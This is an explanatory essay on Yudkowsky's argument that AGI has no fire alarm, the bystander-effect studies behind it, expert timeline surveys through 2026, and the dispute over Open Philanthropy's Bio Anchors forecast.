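# Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for AGI" and his dispute with Open Philanthropy over AI timelines

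## What did Yudkowsky mean by saying that AGI has no fire alarm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, though definitions vary. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defines it as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which is an easier standard to meet than doing so in every task. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a spread of probabilities over the coming years. Its median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. Timelines matter for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, because a solution has to be ready before AGI arrives.

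Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

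Yudkowsky published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" in October 2017. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, now usually called Bio Anchors, that used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing AGI would need. Its median date for AGI was 2052, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. By 2026 a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, according to the same blog's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Yudkowsky attacked the method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month.

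Both of Yudkowsky's essays rest on the view that AGI will predictably come but that nobody can predict the date until perhaps the last year or two. He expects AGI because people keep working on the problem, they make slow progress, and human brains prove that a solution exists. Anyone who waits for a clear date before starting alignment work will therefore start too late. Yudkowsky gave no date in the 2017 essay and insisted that nobody else could give one either, though people sometimes read it as a claim that AGI is near. Half of his argument is about experts who misjudged flight and nuclear fission. The other half is about why people fail to act on evidence, and it starts from an experiment in social psychology.

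### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room, then fed in white smoke through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. When three real students sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

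The 10% figure is fairly easy to explain, since two calm people are some evidence that nothing is wrong. The result for the groups of three is harder to explain. If each student had acted independently, with the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke that students had alone, all three would have kept quiet with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. Practically all of the eight groups should therefore have reported the smoke, but only three did. The experiment was small and the 75% is an estimate, but even if a lone student had only a 50% chance of reporting the smoke, we would expect reports from seven of the eight groups.

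In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gave the two standard explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will take on the burden of acting first. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react, sees only calm faces, and wrongly concludes that there is no emergency. The 2017 essay relies on pluralistic ignorance and emphasizes embarrassment, since nobody wants to be the one who panicked over what turned out to be steam.

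Embarrassment may not be what kept the students in their chairs. Grace (2021), a long reply called "Beyond fire alarms", goes back to what they told the experimenters. (Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI.) The students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire but was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two guessed that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied having paid attention to the other people in the room. Latané and Darley themselves favoured the idea that calm company changes how people interpret an ambiguous event, rather than making them hide a fear they already have. In an earlier study of theirs, people overheard someone having a seizure in another room. Those who believed that four others could hear it too were much less likely to help, which is hard to explain by shame because none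 of the others could see what they did. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) offer a third explanation, that the presence of others increases a bystander's own distress and, depending on personality, the bystander freezes or avoids the scene by reflex.

The difference affects how much would change if researchers could safely voice worries about AGI. If Yudkowsky is right, many are privately worried and would say so. Less would change if Latané and Darley are right, because the researchers sincerely concluded from their colleagues' calm that there was nothing to worry about.

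Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he had read several replications and variations and that the size of the effect was blatant, though he allowed that it might fail to hold up. It has held up, with limits. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants, in research from the 1960s to 2010, and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average (g = −0.35). The reduction was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to stay passive.

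An earlier experiment by Fischer, which The Psychologist reported, found that having company reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

Some later writers claim more than the 2011 review by Fischer and colleagues did. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the review as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. In their abstract, Fischer and colleagues claim only that the effect is weaker in such emergencies, and that the presence of others does no harm in certain dangerous cases. The George Floyd article also cites camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and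 the United Kingdom, where somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. Each person could still be slower to act in a crowd, because a street can hold dozens of people and only one needs to intervene.

These findings probably undercut Yudkowsky's argument little, if at all, even though AGI would be far more dangerous than a violent man if he is right about it. Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly as real. Evidence about AGI is much more ambiguous than the sight of a large man hitting someone, and in that respect it resembles smoke from a vent. The later research does weaken the 10% figure as a guide to society, because bystanders outside the laboratory are seldom actors told to stay calm.

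### Why people leave for an alarm and stay for smoke

Yudkowsky thinks the function of a fire alarm is to get people to leave a building, not, as one might assume, to tell them there is a fire. He could not recall a single time he had left a building because of an alarm and there had actually been a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of one, yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will walk out when the alarm rings.

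Yudkowsky explains that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Everybody in the building hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it, so each of them can leave without losing face.

Yudkowsky therefore argues that people who hesitate when they see smoke are afraid of looking foolish, and that they mistake this fear for doubt about the fire. If they hesitated because they thought a fire too unlikely to be worth the trouble, they would hesitate even more when they heard an alarm, but they don't. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is.

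Grace gives a numerical example of how this could happen. Someone who thinks the risk of fire is 5%, but whose friends might think she is fleeing a 0.01% risk, could be less willing to leave than if the whole group openly shared an estimate of 1%. Grace doubts that this is what usually happens, partly because hardly anyone knows what probability of fire an alarm implies. People also have practical reasons to leave, since the university police will object if they stay and the noise is unbearable. Either reason would empty a dormitory without changing what anyone thinks about embarrassment. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore shows that people respond to something besides the probability of fire, but it doesn't establish what.

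In the case of AI, smoke is a result that looks like a step towards AGI but that a sceptic can still attribute to a narrow trick. Yudkowsky expects plenty of smoke, but he rules out any sign, short of a running AGI, that everyone accepts and knows everyone else accepts: "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it allows that a few people might read the signs correctly. There would still be no alarm, since the rest would not know whom to believe.

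He therefore expects people to keep saying they are uncertain about timelines, and he proposes a way to check whether uncertainty is really what holds them back. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and who feels that this is too little to act on, can imagine that everyone on Earth shared her estimate and agreed on the right response. If acting now feels quite different in that case, even though the probability is the same, then the length of the timeline was not what made her nervous.

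Yudkowsky's thought experiment is useful, but it changes more than how embarrassing it would be to act. If every expert shared my 50% estimate, I would reasonably trust it much more. Some responses also work only if others join in, since a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. So a person could feel very different after the thought experiment and have no reason to be ashamed. The test works best for things one person can usefully do alone, such as spending a year on alignment research.

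### The case against waiting

Yudkowsky was answering people who held that AGI was too far off for anyone to do productive work on its safety yet. He thought this was plainly false, and pointed to research agendas that MIRI and a group including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah had already published. But he was more interested in what the claim implied. If work is impossible now and necessary later, some future event has to mark the change, and the people who wanted to wait had not said what that event would be.

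Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Suppose astronomers pick up radio signals, spot a spaceship and work out that aliens will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it that day, rather than shrug and say thirty years is a long time. Anyone who honestly believed nothing could be done yet would be alarmed at having no ideas.

Yudkowsky says that anyone with good reasons to wait should have a schedule of which projects to start and how many years before the landing each must begin. Without one, he says, they are procrastinating rather than waiting deliberately, and probably haven't looked very hard for things to do today. By his account, nobody had produced the equivalent for AGI, which would name a warning sign and argue how much time it leaves and which projects should begin only then. He predicted that if anybody did, the next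 person to try would name a completely different sign.

Yudkowsky doubts that better evidence will make institutions take AGI seriously, because of what he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that uses a nine-digit number, stored as plain text, as the password to each person's bank accounts and credit (apparently a reference to US Social Security numbers). He says such a country won't fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to react well to the theft would not have built the system. Likewise, he argues, authorities who dismiss a danger thirty years away will also dismiss an ambiguous sign that it may be five years away. He grants that money can reduce overconfidence and political bias in experiments, but the incentives there are immediate and clear, and even they don't eliminate the bias.

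Yudkowsky had seen something similar among MIRI's donors. People who gave one year tended to give the next, while people who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. Exceptions included students who did give once they had good jobs. He suggested that people who meant to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for aligning AGI, and publish it even if it was bad, so that they would at least be embarrassed if it showed no effort.

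I would treat the law as a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky's evidence for it is the password example and his memory of donors, but donors who postpone may simply care less, so they are weak evidence about whether a shock can change an institution. One of Grace's cases, the ozone hole, points the other way. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and a round of national bans seems to have followed. Yudkowsky could answer such cases with his exemption for systems that already do most of the important things right and fail in only one or two steps. But if people identify those systems by checking which ones recovered, no case could ever count against the law.

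A more careful argument for delay is that work is possible today, but much of it will be wasted. Nobody in 2017 knew what kind of system AGI would be, so a method for controlling one kind might be useless for the kind that arrived. The same researchers could also achieve more later, once they had a real system to study. Russell's example shows that thirty years' distance is not by itself an excuse to wait, but it doesn't answer this argument, because his astronomers know both what is coming and when.

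Yudkowsky concedes part of the point. He expected later discoveries to give people more confidence about which approaches were relevant, and his six-monthly exercise assumes, for lack of a better option, that AGI would resemble existing technology. He answers that effort accumulates. People who try to work on the problem this year will do a little better next year, while people who are waiting for a better understanding of AI will want to keep waiting after a year of progress. He adds that if agreement ever arrived, the field would no longer be short of people, and anyone who had waited would have missed the period when one more person mattered most. His argument seems right for learning about the problem and training others to work on it, which stay useful if the technology changes. The worry about wasted effort is much stronger for detailed technical schemes, and the essay doesn't estimate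 how much early work of that sort would remain useful.

### Do people need an alarm?

Grace agrees forcefully with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and has no firm view on whether AGI will have a fire alarm. She disagrees with the idea that people are waiting for one.

First, alarms don't reliably get people to leave. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also sounds. The lone participant jumps up to investigate, while the participants sitting among actors stay where they are. The psychologist in the film told her that the experiment was genuine and used real participants but that the team never wrote it up, so it is an anecdote more than a result. She also cites the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could smell the smoke and hear the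 alarms. And if people know that others sometimes sit through alarms, hearing one can't make them sure that everyone now thinks it fine to leave, which common knowledge requires.

In her view, people instead build up to leaving in small steps. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next less awkward, so a group can end up outside without any single moment that made it acceptable to go. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. One woman in the film said that she had been looking for "even just the slightest little thing" from the others that she could react to. Once a few people have left, others can join them, which takes less nerve than going first.

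On a larger scale, she points to climate change and the early worries about recombinant DNA. In both cases, concern spread from a few people despite the objections of others, and she knows of no alarm that set it off. She also uses AI as an example. In a survey of machine learning researchers that she helped run, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

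She also observes that fire alarms are man-made. Someone chose how much smoke should set one off, and someone made the rule that people then leave. Neither making that rule nor obeying it makes a person look frightened. She therefore suggests building alarms for AI the same way, by choosing measurable thresholds early, getting respected institutions to agree on what each one means and what precautions it calls for, and then publishing how close the technology has come. Yudkowsky looked for an alarm among AI's achievements, and he had good reason to think that people would keep arguing about those. His essay's only real argument against an alarm agreed on beforehand is that institutions as bad as he thinks ours are would ignore it.

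Her advice therefore differs from his. She says that someone who has concluded that AGI isn't worth worrying about shouldn't rush into safety work merely because there will be no fire alarm, since the same reasoning would apply to any number of imaginary dangers. It would be better for them to ask how much of their calm comes from the people around them, correct for that, and keep watching the evidence. She also isn't sure that groups are wrong, since people may be too easily alarmed when they are alone.

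This is a fair correction to Yudkowsky's use of the metaphor, but it doesn't resolve his main practical worry. Gradual escalation can get everyone out of a building if the fire spreads slowly enough. In a footnote, Grace says that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects society will agree to act too late.

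## Can experts read the signs, and has any sign been accepted as an alarm?

Yudkowsky doubts both that specialists can see AGI coming and that everyone else can know which specialists to believe. If both were true, society could manage without an alarm. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* he argues that five years before a technology arrives, it often still seems decades away, sometimes even to the people who are about to build it.

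Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do this", and that a researcher can be in that position two years before a breakthrough as well as fifty. He accepts that such estimates are sometimes right, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when a technology is distant and 60% of the time when it is two years off. Hearing them say it then multiplies the odds that the technology is distant by only 1.5 (90 divided by 60). Yudkowsky in effect claims that the two rates are nearly equal, which would make the forecast almost useless as evidence.

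One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge in a field, while most researchers have average knowledge. A researcher who can't see how to build AGI therefore has little evidence about whether the leading project can. Another reason is that tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how old the field's neural network results had to be before a single computer science graduate could reproduce any of them in a week. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what a graduate can do in a week, so the difficulty they feel is little evidence of how far away AGI is.

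Events in November 2026 fit the point about the best knowledge. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people outside the company then reconsidered their timelines. They had evidently been missing something that insiders could measure, but they found out much sooner than Yudkowsky's historical examples would suggest.

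### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky's best-known example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew two years later. The evidence for the remark is a speech Wright gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that Wright may have invented the story, misremembered it, or been venting frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, during years of work on the problem, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts make in public.

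Enrico Fermi's forecast is better documented. In 1939 he called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when someone asked what he meant, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, objected that ten percent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. In December 1942 Fermi ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky describes Fermi's estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. *Failures in technology forecasting?* notes that things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, so the forecast may not have been bad. A commenter on this reply answered that Fermi still lacked most of the information he needed less than four years before he succeeded. Both can be right, since a forecaster can be well calibrated and still give no useful warning.

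Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction very soon afterwards, partly because the remark had annoyed him. The 2020 reply treats this failure as less surprising because the forecast helped bring about its own refutation. Another commenter thought this made matters worse, since nobody could have predicted that effect either. Ord also mentions that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. Yudkowsky uses the case mainly to illustrate his point about tools. Physicists in 1933 split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with particles, but in a chain reaction each split would trigger others.

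The bigger problem is that Yudkowsky and Ord probably looked for failed forecasts, or remembered the ones that suited their argument. Anyone who searches the whole history of technology will find a few spectacular failures, whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The atomic bomb was also a wartime secret, which even Harry Truman didn't learn about until he became president, while AI research has been much more open. In the invented example above, the cases show that the 60% isn't really zero, but they can't distinguish 60% from 6%. They are a good answer to anyone who treats an expert's "decades away" as settling the matter, but they don't establish that experts can hardly ever time a breakthrough.

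### Asking researchers for something specific

Yudkowsky's most aggressive claim is that people who confidently call AGI distant mostly have no model of progress. The law professor Ryan Calo expressed that kind of confidence when he claimed, citing an overwhelming scientific consensus, that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all of human cognition. A contributor to Cato Unbound objected to his claim in 2018.

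Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, on which a recent program had scored between 50 and 60%. In these, a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".

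Both answers turned out to be right. The two years ended around the start of 2019, and in February 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 set a record of about 71% on the standard set of Winograd schemas. The forecast was only narrowly right, because Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90% in *WinoGrande* before the end of that year. The dishwasher took longer. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading one by itself, though a company's video isn't enough to establish how reliably the robot can do this.

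So the panellists who answered knew something about their field. The silence is also weaker evidence than Yudkowsky thinks, because he asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires knowing exactly where the boundary between possible and impossible lies. A running coach can be sure that nobody will run a three-minute mile in the next two years and still hesitate to name the slowest time that nobody will beat. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should have some shorter-term predictions ready.

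Surveys support Yudkowsky better. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues polled 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked most of the researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. They asked the others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the corresponding figure was 121 years. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, but it was 77 years later.

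The gap between the two questions remains. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put both to 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and got 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, attributes the later date for occupations to the fact that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the 2017 version, at least, asked only whether the machines "could be built". Wording can evidently move the answer by more years than many researchers expect to wait, so 2047 deserves little weight as a date. The 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047 is more informative, because the questions had barely changed between the two surveys.

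*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a smaller and newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked panellists in April and May 2026 when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is close to asking when an alarm will ring. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. That amounts to only about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, gave a median of 2047. These forecasts depend partly on how long panellists expect people to go on disagreeing, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 followed by years of argument could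 have given a late date.

### Why passing a milestone doesn't settle the argument

Some people once thought a computer would need to be well on the way to AGI to win the world chess championship. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, using techniques that were hard to apply to anything else. Yudkowsky says people mostly learned that chess is easier than they had thought. He expects this to happen repeatedly, because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs, and the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

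AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at Go, was harder to dismiss, though a sceptic could always say that Go, too, had turned out to be easy. According to Cato Unbound, the consensus before it won was that such a program was at least five to ten years away. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo applied fairly general methods to one game, and concluded that general learning was easier to achieve than he had believed. But he admitted that he couldn't tell whether winning at Go usually comes ten years before AGI, since knowing that would take statistics from a thousand Earths.

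In *How to Know if AI Is About to Destroy Civilization* (2020), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a list of warning signs. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. The signs were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and AI that passes limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. Etzioni, a sceptic about AI risk, thought that after one of these signs appeared there would still be ample time to design off switches and decide what AI must not be allowed to do.

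Programs had nearly passed the Winograd test before Etzioni published it as a canary, since the 90% score came from his own institute. The institute's researchers suspected that programs were exploiting quirks in the sentences, so they built a harder test. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within set areas. AI systems have outscored physicians at diagnosing difficult simulated cases, though that is not the same as practising medicine. AI agents can also design and run machine learning experiments, but people usually still choose the goal. One can argue that all four canaries have died or that only one has, and Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement.

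Other proposed signs have not been accepted as alarms either. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tests that AI has passed without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It suggests that a result such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if enough people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but no such agreement was in place.

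### Has the prediction held?

Worrying about AGI in public has become far more respectable since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Yudkowsky says a fire alarm also works by establishing common knowledge.

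Public attention grew in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears of out-of-control AI. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) describes dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere calling for new safety rules. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the alarm to a series of incidents and warnings from AI researchers.

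Yudkowsky got part of this wrong. He predicted that any general panic would start for terrible reasons, such as a Hollywood film, and would focus on trivial dangers, but this one started with researchers and concerned loss of control. He allowed that, very soon before the end, the signs might become so blatant that people could call AGI ten years away without embarrassment. If AGI arrives in the next year or two, 2026 fits that exception. The 2023 statement fits it less well, though its signers gave no date. He also put a significant probability on few signs being visible outside a secret project, which hasn't happened.

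Yudkowsky has done much better on timing, where experts still disagree widely. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may come as soon as next year. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and devotes a section of the same post to the many sceptics. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, cited in Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before METR published its findings. Even so, the estimates range from "already" to "after 2050", so experts have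 not agreed on a sign.

Forecasters who study the same data disagree as well. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their original model relied on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, partly because people strongly disagree about whether the task-length trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters 8%. When the forecasters considered scenarios in which AI beats human researchers at month-long projects, the estimate rose only to 18%. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined sceptics pointing out that no AI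 could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. The disagreement continues even though AI can now do both.

People are no closer to agreeing on what to do. Many want AI development to slow. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) put the share who hold that view at 64%. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers would slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, existential danger was not their main answer. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, while China has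 called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Those who think the danger is close also disagree about how to respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December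 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) instead attacks Anthropic for rushing to build AI that can improve itself.

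## Can the brain or evolution tell us how much computing AGI needs?

Human brains are the only working example of general intelligence, so forecasters have long tried to predict when AGI will arrive by asking when computers will match them. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is a much more elaborate attempt to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford that much.

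### From a brain to a date

The calculation starts with how fast a brain computes. Cotra's central estimate for a human brain is about 10¹⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second. She assumes a transformative system would need ten times as many, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020.

Cotra next estimates the system's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that training sets. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. To keep up with people, who speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, a network would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a system running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centres her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of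 synapses in a brain.

The cost of training follows from a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the system does per second of thinking at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, and reflects the observation that larger networks need more data. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of thinking each example takes. Roughly, it is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well.

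Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. A program that handles customer service calls might need a horizon of a few minutes at most. Perhaps it needs only the time it takes to produce a word, because the right answer seldom depends on how the call ends. But a transformative system may also need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations that each lasted years, and its training examples might have to be as long.

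The median estimate of the computing required ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, even the lower figure is enough for 10¹⁵ seconds of thinking, or about 32 million years. The method therefore assumes that machines learn far less from an hour of experience than people do.

Three of the report's six anchors are versions of this calculation with short, medium and long horizons. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts their medians at about 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP in its textbook. The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but sets the number of parameters at only about the number of bytes in the human genome. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain does in a human lifetime, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation all animal brains did during the evolution of the human brain.

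Cotra puts the most weight on the three neural network anchors. According to CeSIA, the lifetime anchor has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP and gets only 5% of the weight. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains that all six anchors together get 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The rest of the report estimates when someone could afford the computing needed. It assumes that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that developers spend more and more on their largest training runs. Over ten years, the first trend multiplies computing per dollar by 16. If algorithms also take two and a half years per halving, each unit of computing achieves 16 times as much, so a dollar achieves 256 times as much. The report limits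 the total improvement in algorithms to a factor of between 10 and 100,000, and the improvement in hardware to a factor of about two million by 2100.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a median date of 2052, and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Strictly speaking, the model estimates the chance that enough computation will be affordable, which Cotra treated as a rough central estimate for when transformative AI will arrive.

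In *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the draft, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media, since the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### The missing graph of knowledge

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky writes both Open Philanthropy's lines and his own. His main argument is that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing AGI takes at each level of it. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast.

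Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if aliens confirmed the law, we would know only that the danger was growing. We couldn't predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum. He compares a forecaster who studies the brain's computation because it is the part he can estimate to someone looking for his keys under the streetlight.

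Karnofsky, defending his own organisation's report, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism attacks an assumption the report doesn't make. He quoted passages in which Cotra says her median can be useful even if transformative AI arrives by a very different path, because by the time the brute-force route is affordable, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when data and testing could delay progress, and too pessimistic about dates like 2075, by which time somebody would probably have found an entirely different path.

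Karnofsky had already conceded in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that AI "almost certainly won't" develop the way the model supposes. He says that Bio Anchors, unlike a climate model that tries to include every major influence on temperature, leaves out factors that will obviously matter. He uses Bio Anchors to set limits on what one can reasonably believe. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, because developers could by then afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks. His own probabilities were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

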